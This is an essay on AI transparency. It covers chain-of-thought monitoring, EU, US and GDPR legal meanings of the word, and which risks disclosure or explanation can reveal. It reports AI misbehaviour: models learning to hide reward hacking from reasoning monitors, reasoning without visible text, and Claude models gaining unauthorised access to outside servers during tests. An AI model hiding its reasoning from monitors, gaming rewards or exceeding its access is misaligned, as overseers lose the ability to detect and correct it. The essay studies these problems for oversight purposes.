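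Training does not require a model's written reasoning to be a complete record of how it reached its answer. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for their final answers, and the reasoning takes whatever form helps to produce them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that models write out their reasoning mainly because it improves their performance, and that its use to a reader is secondary. Korbak and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the reasoning ungraded, because a model penalised for signs of bad intentions in its final answers learns to keep them out of those answers but has less reason to keep them out of its reasoning.

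### The argument for calling it transparency

The argument has three premises:

1. A model cannot do a hard task without writing intermediate text.
2. That text contains the steps by which the model does the task.
3. A reader can follow the text.

If all three are true, a reader can see how the model did the task. Korbak and colleagues make a weaker claim. They think current models must use the text as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand it, but they warn that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it. They conclude that the text is worth monitoring, which usually means having a second AI system read it and flag anything suspicious. A model is monitorable to the extent that monitors can detect its misbehavior.

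They also distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. A monitor can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but only the need to write supports the first premise. The tendency could disappear with the next round of training.

### Whether hard tasks need written text

The point about layers is sound for a standard transformer, but it does not establish how hard a task must be before the model has to write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

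This ability seems to come from the same improvements that make models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity. (A base model is the result of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) Perplexity measures how badly it predicts:

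perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in a test passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining exists to lower this number, so a developer can't easily avoid the side effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish its own figures.

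Changes in architecture can have the same effect. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs text through the same layers several times before producing a token. If the 100-layer model looped five times, it could do 500 steps in sequence without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that new architectures might remove the need to write altogether.

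The first premise therefore still holds for long tasks, though the threshold for what counts as long is rising. Forty minutes of a student's time is much less than the day or more of skilled work that models now do as agents, but nobody knows how time spent on competition mathematics translates to a task such as planning a cyberattack. Korbak and colleagues thought many of the worst harms would likely require extended reasoning, but left the question open.

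### Whether the text contains the steps

Researchers often test the second premise by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a misleading hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind as evidence that written reasoning is incomplete.

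*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints and compared their reasoning with the answers a user would see. A monitor reading only the answers would miss the 55.4% of cases in which a model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. For two of the models, it would miss more than 90%. The reasoning was therefore much more informative than the answers, and a company that withholds it withholds useful information. But in another 11.8% of cases, the models acknowledged the hint in neither place, so even a reader with all the text would have missed some of the hints' influence.

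These experiments are weaker evidence against the second premise than they look. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests typically use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing anything. If it doesn't need the text, the text can leave out a hint without contradicting a claim about hard tasks. (The same goes for Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added 36 and 59, which it gave after it had answered.)

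*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested a model on a medical diagnosis task difficult enough that it needed to write out its reasoning. The patient's sex strongly influenced the model's diagnoses, yet the model almost never mentioned that influence. Perhaps it needed the text to work through the symptoms but could take sex into account in its activations at each step. The result shows that a model may need to write out some of its reasoning and still omit factors that affect its answer, and a reader can't tell from the text what is missing.

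### Whether a reader can follow it

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits readability into two scores, legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a typical person could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage measures whether that person could get from the question to the model's answer without adding any reasoning of their own. A complete mathematical proof would score 4.

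Such scores are useful for noticing whether models drift from ordinary English, which Korbak and colleagues feared might happen as developers scale up training that rewards only correct answers. They don't measure faithfulness, because a model that found an answer by a shortcut and then wrote out a textbook proof could score 4 on both.

A model might also leave things out on purpose. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning when told to, which it considered good news. It found that this control quickly worsened with more post-training (training after pretraining). By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, and training on text from other models could both increase control. AISI's tests also found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving out specified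 content, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. These models were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

### A useful but fragile source of evidence

Monitoring can work without all three premises, as long as enough of the relevant reasoning appears in the text often enough. Korbak and colleagues report that models that cheat on a task have written things as blunt as "Let's hack". *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. But Korbak and colleagues cautioned that, on tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

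They called monitorability fragile because it depends on how developers train models today. Their clearest worry was that a developer might reward the reasoning itself for looking acceptable. Google has since published an example in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning, reward hacking (getting the reward by a shortcut the developers did not intend) became more common, while words associated with it became rarer. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. The run with pressure was not part of any released model, but it is fairly direct evidence that developers can train a model to stop mentioning its reward hacking without stopping the hacking itself.

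Disclosing a model's reasoning can conflict with keeping it faithful. If companies showed users the full reasoning, more people could spot problems in it, but a company embarrassed by what its model writes would be tempted to train the text to look better. Korbak and colleagues therefore declined to recommend either showing the reasoning or hiding it, though they asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability in system cards.

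OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on the subject, including an evaluation by AISI. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI was therefore open about the model in its published documentation, even though the model's reasoning had become less revealing. Critics also noticed the decline. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes a September debate among safety researchers over whether anyone could watch the model while it worked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 joint paper.

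Other developers have reported similar declines, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models could more often escape notice by monitors that saw only their actions, which makes the loss of readable reasoning more serious. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

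Developers may be able to reverse it deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. The measure is mutual information:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the reasoning C. If two outputs are equally likely and the reasoning shows which one will follow, it provides one bit. Bakker and Anwar tried this method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to write reasoning that satisfies one. But it may not help with the diagnosis problem, because reasoning about symptoms can make a diagnosis entirely predictable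 without mentioning that the patient's sex affected it.

### Which sense written reasoning satisfies

Releasing a model's written reasoning is a narrow form of disclosure. People learn what the model wrote on one occasion, but nothing about the company's data, tests or conduct.

A model's written reasoning comes closest to an explanation of outputs, although the model writes it to reach an answer, not to inform anybody. How good an explanation it is depends mainly on the task. When an agent spends a day repairing a program, its reasoning will usually contain much of the plan, the intermediate results and the false starts, because later steps depend on them. An engineer could use it to find where the work went wrong, but she could not assume that it included every influence. If the model could have answered a question without writing, she should treat the reasoning as a hypothesis about how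 it reached the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering the text partway through and seeing whether the answer changes. They would still have to study the activations to learn how the model's layers get from one sentence to the next, so written reasoning does not provide mechanistic understanding for either kind of task.

A bank that used a reasoning model to decide on loans could not rely on the model's written reasoning to rule out that postcode affected its decisions. It would still have to rerun applications with the postcode changed, preferably many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

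## How laws and official guidance use the word

Many laws and official guidelines on AI call for transparency, but they differ in what information should be disclosed and who should receive it. For example, if a bank tests its model by rerunning loan applications with a different postcode, the law determines whether it has to tell anyone the results.

The word was already common in ethics guidelines before most of these laws existed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. They counted eight terms as transparency, including explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. A company's guidelines would therefore have counted whether they promised to publish source code or only to give customers reasons for decisions.

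As Jobin and colleagues stress, the 73 documents therefore agree less than one might expect from their number. Guidelines that called for more disclosure named different things to disclose, including the use of AI, source code, a system's limitations, who is responsible for it, and investments in AI. They also differed on methods. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, while the private sector proposed most of the technical solutions.

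Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, listed the terms that policymakers and technologists use when they discuss this subject. "Transparency" is on both lists. Policymakers also talk about accountability, legibility, traceability and redress, and technologists about explainability, interpretability and recourse. Bell and colleagues treat "redress" and "recourse" as two names for the same thing, but a lawyer might not. By their definition, recourse is a person's ability to understand an outcome and what they could do to change it. Redress usually means a remedy for a wrong. An applicant who learns that she needs $1,000 less debt has recourse, and she gets redress if a court makes the bank compensate her. (Bell and colleagues also describe a survey of guidelines, apparently the one by Jobin and colleagues, as finding that 87% try to increase explainability,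 which is narrower than what Jobin and colleagues counted.)

### The European Union's definition

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that made transparency a requirement for trustworthy AI. PANELFIT, a European data protection project, lists the requirement's three parts as traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the system's data, labelling, algorithms and decisions. This record-keeping becomes disclosure only when somebody outside the organisation sees the records. In the passage that Bell and colleagues quote, communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

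The group's "explainability" is the least unified of the three because it covers both a system's technical processes and the related human decisions, such as where to use the system. For example, a bank that explains why it chose a neural network for loans is explaining its own decision rather than the network's technical processes.

The EU's AI Act has a similar definition in Recital 27, which the online guide *Transparency Obligations* quotes. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law and help courts interpret its articles, but they are not binding. Recital 27 calls for "appropriate traceability and explainability", for telling people when they are interacting with AI, and for informing deployers about a system's capabilities and limitations. Unlike the expert group's three headings, it also includes informing affected people about their rights. The 2024 paper *False Sense of Security in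 Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* overlooks this passage when it claims that the Act does not refer to explainability, but it is right that the Act sets no precise threshold for it.

The rest of the Act divides these tasks among several provisions.

| Provision | What it calls for | Who learns something | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Outputs that deployers can interpret; instructions for use | Deployers | Disclosure; explanation of outputs (in part) |
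| Article 50 | Notice that AI is in use; marks on AI-generated content | People who encounter the system or its content | Disclosure |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Documentation of general-purpose models | Authorities; companies that build on the model | Disclosure |
| Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision | The affected person | Explanation of outputs (in part); disclosure |
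| Recitals 102 and 104 | Published weights, architecture and usage information | Anyone | Disclosure |

Some of these duties already apply and others do not. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the resulting dates:

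- Since 2 August 2025, the duties on general-purpose models have applied.
- Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has applied, except that some providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking outputs.
- From 2 December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, will apply to listed uses such as credit scoring.
- From 2 August 2028, those rules will also apply to AI built into regulated products.

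### What "sufficiently transparent" requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must also come with instructions containing the information listed in the article. The corresponding Recital 72 sounds more ambitious, since it says deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works".

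Taken literally, the recital would require something close to mechanistic understanding, which the supplier of the bank's neural network could not provide. The drafters more likely meant the kind of understanding a driver has of a car, because the recital's next sentence is about instructions for use and the article itself requires only that deployers can interpret the output.

"Interpret" is ambiguous too. Suppose the network gives an applicant a score of 580. The supplier's manual could state that about 6% of people with scores near 580 default within a year, and that the score is unreliable for the self-employed. On a loose reading, a bank clerk could then interpret the score and use it appropriately without knowing why this applicant got 580. On a stricter reading, the clerk would need to know which facts about the applicant lowered her score.

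The list of what the instructions must contain supports the less demanding reading. Providers must describe a system's technical capabilities for giving information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such capabilities seems to have nothing to describe. Most of the other items are ordinary disclosure, such as the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, its foreseeable risks, the hardware it needs and how to keep its logs.

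Someone arguing for the stricter reading could reply that the list is only a minimum, and that the duty to design a transparent system is separate. The article also requires an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so the drafters evidently knew that there is more than one type, but they did not say which type suits which system. Technical standards might eventually do so, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it was about quality management.

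The Act comes closest to requiring information about a model's internals in its rules for the documentation that providers must prepare to show they comply. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, quote the Commission's 2021 draft, which required this documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". They read this as clearly requiring explainability. But a provider could probably meet this requirement by describing what its engineers chose, such as the network's layers and inputs, without knowing what rules the network learned.

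### Notices, marks and documentation

Article 50 uses "transparency" in a much simpler sense. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current text. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them and disclose deep fakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

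A chatbot's provider could satisfy the first of these duties with one sentence on the opening screen, even if nobody understood the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* cover only this article, so a company can follow official guidance on "transparency obligations" in full without considering how a system reaches its answers.

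The duties on providers of general-purpose models concern documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the first two. A provider must keep technical documentation of a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and show it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. It must also give a second set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the contents of this second set and uses the term "Transparency Information" for it in the heading.

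The general public is not entitled to either set of documentation, but it does get a summary of the training content. The authorities must protect any trade secrets in the documentation they receive. The articles clearly specify who receives what, although the arrangement may seem strange to a reader who takes "transparency" to mean openness to the public.

### The right to an explanation

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86* of the EU AI Act, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer whose decision, such as refusing a loan, was based on a high-risk system's output and significantly harmed them. The article covers most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, but it does not contain the word "transparency".

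The deployer must explain the role that the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. When the deployer is a bank, the first requirement is disclosure about the bank's procedure. The second is an explanation of the bank's decision, which may not be the same as the network's output. If the bank refuses everyone with a score below 600, it could tell an applicant that the network scored her at 580 and that the minimum was 600. Those are arguably the main elements of the decision, but the wording leaves it unclear whether she is also entitled to know why the network gave her 580.

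Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may do so. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024) recounts a long dispute over this phrase. Some scholars thought it gave people a right to an explanation, while others, including Wachter and Mittelstadt, thought it gave them only a right to learn that an automated system existed and how it worked in general.

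The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. The agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. When she asked for more information, it claimed the rest was a trade secret.

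An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the woman the agency had scored should receive the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

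The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They decided that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

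The judgment uses "transparent" in yet another sense, to describe the information itself. The GDPR requires companies to give people information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", so a letter to a customer is transparent if she can understand it. A company can therefore disclose its whole formula and still fail the transparency requirement if customers can't understand it.

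The words "actually applied" matter as much, because they in effect require the explanation to be faithful. An agency can't satisfy them with a plausible story about equal weighting if it calculated the score another way. The judges required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference if its real assessment had produced another result.

The same requirement is less clear for a company that uses a neural network, because there may be nobody who can state the network's principles. The judges also wrote of a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved". Their example of an adequate explanation was a counterfactual, which a company can produce without examining the network's weights. This suggests that the phrase does not call for mechanistic understanding, although it could be read that way.

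The judges also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under this ruling, the information disclosed to an official can differ from the explanation the applicant receives.

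An AlgoSoc commentary, written before legislators adopted the AI Act, asked what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation. One answer is that the GDPR's right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 has no such condition. It should therefore cover decisions by a clerk who considers the network's score. The difference is smaller than it looks because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it.

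American lenders have a comparable duty. Bell and colleagues report that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give each refused applicant a specific reason, even if an AI system made the decision. Lenders choose the reason from a standard list of codes, such as one for too many recently opened accounts with balances. These reasons are easy to understand, but the list may have no entry for what lowered the applicant's score.

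### NIST and the OECD

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes unusual care to distinguish transparency from explainability and interpretability. According to its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, transparency can answer "what happened" in a system, explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

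NIST uses "transparency" mostly to mean disclosure, covering design choices, training data, intended uses, and who decided to deploy a system and when. This is much broader than its short description of transparency as "what happened" in the system. NIST uses "interpretability" to refer to the meaning of an output, and recommends improving it by describing why a system made a particular prediction, which is close to explaining outputs.

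NIST defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation. That resembles mechanistic understanding, but NIST recommends addressing a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in a way adapted to the reader's role and skill. It doesn't require anyone to test the description by intervening on the model. NIST's terms are also roughly the reverse of those in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose glossary uses "interpretability" for a model's inner workings.

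In a draft, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether a system's output is sufficient to evaluate compliance. The final version, in 2023, instead used the word to mean the availability of information about the system and its outputs. An agency that bought software in 2021 because it was transparent in the draft's sense might find that it does not meet the final version's definition.

The OECD's AI principles, which governments first adopted in 2019, combine "transparency and explainability" in one principle. Under this principle, organisations should promote a general understanding of AI, tell people when they are interacting with it, and help those affected understand and challenge its outputs. NIST's separation of the two lets an auditor report that a company publishes plenty of information but can't give reasons for individual decisions. The OECD's principle makes it harder for a government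 to adopt one without the other, but a company could publish a general brochure about its AI and claim to follow the principle.

### Laws on the most advanced models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, covers frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is named for this approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks.

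"Transparency" in the title of California's law therefore means disclosure. The law does not require a developer to know how its model computes an answer or to explain a particular answer. New York and Illinois adopted the same approach, so their frameworks also depend mainly on companies reporting what they do.

This fits the law's purpose. Singer and colleagues argue that governments have too little evidence about the risks of frontier models to know which rules would work, and that the companies hold much of the expertise. Disclosure can give the government some of that evidence, even if a developer does not understand why its model behaves as it does.

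### Whether explanation has displaced disclosure

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, think the shift towards explanation has damaged the idea of transparency. They distinguish two ways an institution can inform people. It can release the original material, such as documents and meeting transcripts, and let outsiders draw their own conclusions, or it can keep the material and describe or explain it. They consider only the first to be transparency in its core meaning, and they argue that writers and legislators concerned with AI have replaced it with the second.

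Busuioc and colleagues object to counting an explanation as transparency, mainly because of the power this gives the organisation under scrutiny. The organisation writes the explanation, so it controls what people see, and often nobody outside checks it. If an explanation is enough, a company no longer needs to reveal how its system works, and secrecy becomes easier to defend. They cite the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm disproportionately flagged parents with a migration background for childcare benefit checks. When victims tried to challenge the algorithm, officials told them they could not access its inputs.

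The Dun & Bradstreet case, decided later, supports much of this. The agency gave the woman an explanation that apparently did not match the assessment that had counted against her, and she learned this only because she went to court. The judgment partly remedies the problem, since a company can no longer keep the underlying information from everyone by calling it a trade secret. But an authority or a judge sees that information first, and the public may never see it. Busuioc and colleagues would probably say this is better than secrecy but is not transparency.

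Their argument works less well for the computation inside a trained model. They contrast disclosure, which involves little or no mediation, with explanations that someone has prepared. This contrast suits a meeting transcript, which a citizen can read. But if the tax authority had used a large neural network and published its weights, parents would still have needed researchers to run experiments and describe the results. The practical question would then have been whether the researchers were independent of the authority.

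Gyevnar and colleagues also reject the idea that transparency is the same as explainability, but they draw a different conclusion, that the legal concept has to be broader than any technical property. They write that computer scientists working on explainable AI treat transparency as a property of an algorithm, whereas in law it is a quality of the relations between a system and its users, developers, owners and wider society. In law, transparency is also a means to other ends, such as allocating blame or letting people contest decisions, and different ends may need different kinds of transparency.

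On this view, engineers would do better to ask which designs help or hinder the law's purpose than to read legal demands for transparency as a specification and complain that it is vague. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that if the technical concept replaced the legal one, the law would leave many harms unaddressed. For instance, a bank could attach SHAP values to every refusal and never disclose that it had not tested for discrimination.

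Gyevnar and colleagues also see a danger in legislators overestimating what explanation methods can do. The 2021 draft required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of it, which they consider surely impossible for a black box. They also think an incorrect explanation is arguably more harmful than none, and they want assessors to check explanations as strictly as other parts of a system.

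The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Both discuss the 2021 draft, not the adopted Act, and both object to treating a generated explanation as a substitute for all other forms of transparency. Busuioc and colleagues want to restore one core meaning, whereas Gyevnar and colleagues accept several if the law defines their scope better. The second position is easier to reconcile with the adopted Act, in which an applicant, a deployer and a regulator need different things. But it can obscure a warning contained in the first, that when a law accepts several kinds of transparency, companies will tend to supply the one that costs them least.

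### Harmless breadth and real equivocation

The breadth of the word "transparency" does no harm when each use makes clear who must learn what. The heading of Article 50 of the EU AI Act mentions transparency, but readers are unlikely to think that a notice on a chatbot explains its answers. Recital 27 uses the word to cover several things, but it lists them.

Recital 72 of the EU AI Act sets a more ambitious goal for transparency than Article 13 does, though anyone who reads both can see the difference. A deployer who reads only the recital will expect to understand how the system works, but the article may entitle the deployer only to usable scores and a good manual.

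Equivocation is more serious. It occurs when an argument uses one word in two senses, so that its conclusion does not follow. The clearest example in the Act concerns open weights. According to ai-act-law.eu's text of *Recital 102*, openly licensed general-purpose models "should be considered to ensure high levels of transparency" if their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and usage. The European Commission's text of *Recital 104* then provides that such models should be exempt from the Act's "transparency-related requirements". The implied argument is:

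1. The Act requires transparency from providers of general-purpose models.
2. A model with published weights is already transparent.
3. Its provider therefore does not need to meet the requirements.

In the first step, transparency means documents about how the provider trained and tested the model and what the tests found. In the second, it means anyone can download the model's weights. A person with the weights can run new tests but can't learn from the weights which tests the provider ran before release, or whether it ignored a bad result.

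Recital 104 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law, so providers of open models must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The same reasoning applies to the testing process and evaluation results, but the recital does not extend it to them. It also withholds the documentation exemption from models that pose a systemic risk, even if "the model is transparent", so for those models it does not treat published weights as a substitute for documentation.

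The exemption may be good policy anyway. Recital 102 cites the benefits of open models for research, innovation and economic growth, and companies that build on an open model can examine it themselves. Legislators could reasonably decide that these benefits outweigh the loss of some documents. They could make that argument without calling the model transparent, and it would have the advantage of acknowledging the loss.

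The recitals are also in tension with the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. The judges held that a complex formula does not give a customer meaningful information, and a file of weights is part of a very long formula. The two can be reconciled because researchers can use such a file and a phone customer cannot. But if a bank used an open-weight model to refuse someone a loan and told her that EU law considers the model highly transparent, the recital would support that description and the bank would still owe her an explanation.

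## Which risks each kind of transparency can expose

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula and approves any score above zero:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 20 × max(0, code − 9)

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of pounds, and the code is a number that staff enter to record how the application arrived. The bank's supplier tested the formula on thousands of past forms, all with a code of 9 or less, so the last term was always zero. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores 8 − 9, or −1, and the bank refuses her. If a clerk enters the same application with code 10, the last term adds 20, the score is 19, and the bank approves it.

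A completely honest supplier can still miss this. It can list the three inputs in its documentation, describe the test forms and truthfully report that the code made no difference in any test. Explanations of the tested cases also leave out the last term. With a baseline of zero, Shapley attribution gives income +8, debt −9 and the code 0. The counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant is that she would have got the loan with an income of 5. LIME gives the code a coefficient of zero, provided its altered copies use only codes from the test forms. These explanations are all correct. Trying code 10 would reveal its effect, but nothing in the tested cases gives anyone a reason to try it.

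Anyone who reads the formula can see the last term and work out that code 10 gets an application approved unless three times the debt exceeds twice the income by 20 or more. But they can't tell why the term is there. A programmer may have left it in after a test, the bank may once have had a special rule for some product, or an employee may have wanted a way to approve loans for friends. To find out, an investigator would need emails, records of changes to the code, and people to question.

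### Why nobody can read a large network this way

The last term works like a unit in a neural network, but a large network has a great many units, and few of their inputs have labels such as "code". A rule like this one could also be spread across many units.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. A network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of units on and off, and each pattern gives a different formula. Testers see only the patterns their own inputs produce. An auditor could list every unit that stayed at zero throughout the tests, but in a large language model the list would probably include many units that respond to rare and harmless things.

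Researchers therefore have to find features and circuits by experiment. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model optimises for. They doubt that testing inputs and outputs alone could rule out a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular input triggers. The loan formula supports their argument, since a tester would find its last term only by trying a high enough code. But the formula was easy to read, and the evidence from experiments on real networks is more mixed.

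### What a developer did or failed to do

Negligent or concealed conduct is a matter for disclosure. Suppose two companies have identical copies of a model, and one spent six months testing it while the other skipped the tests. The weights are the same, number for number, so no experiment on them could show which company did the testing. Weights are no better as a record of incidents. If a model broke into a stranger's server and the company deleted the logs, the weights would be the same as before. (A company might later train a model on documents about the incident, which could leave some trace, but an investigator could hardly count on it.)

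Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Staff found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for METR, they came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

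The fourth incident is a good argument for disclosure to outside evaluators, even though METR did not find it, because preparing the files for someone else exposed a gap in the company's own search. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

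Anthropic chose to search the logs and publish what it found. With a less willing company, a regulator would need the power to demand the logs, or an employee would have to come forward, but no one would need to understand the model.

### Unlawful or biased decisions

All three kinds of transparency can help expose bias. Disclosure lets a regulator compare a bank's decisions across groups, which can reveal bias even if the bank's explanations hide it. It also lets the regulator check whether the bank had permission to use its training data. Explanations of outputs can show that a particular decision depended on something it shouldn't have, as when Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals for black law students changed the students' race to white.

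The evidence for mechanistic understanding is less direct. Much of it comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of a language model. One describes an activation from the original model in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

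These descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation that the model could have inferred from the conversation. They also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently treated the user as a non-native English speaker. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the model still replied in Russian after researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers eventually traced the behaviour to faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

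A model that guesses someone's origin and treats them differently is close to what worries lending regulators. But replying in the wrong language isn't discrimination in a loan decision. To demonstrate that, researchers would have to intervene on the bank's own neural network.

### Misuse of known capabilities

To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, people need to know what it can do and how often it refuses. Developers can test both without knowing how the model stores its knowledge of chemistry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. When testers ran it as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic normally applies, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model they evaluated.

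Outsiders would have struggled to obtain the second result because the model they can use has those safeguards. Published tests are therefore the most direct evidence about this risk. Explanations of outputs add little, because a health ministry could not infer what else a chatbot can do from a faithful account of why it answered one question about toxins.

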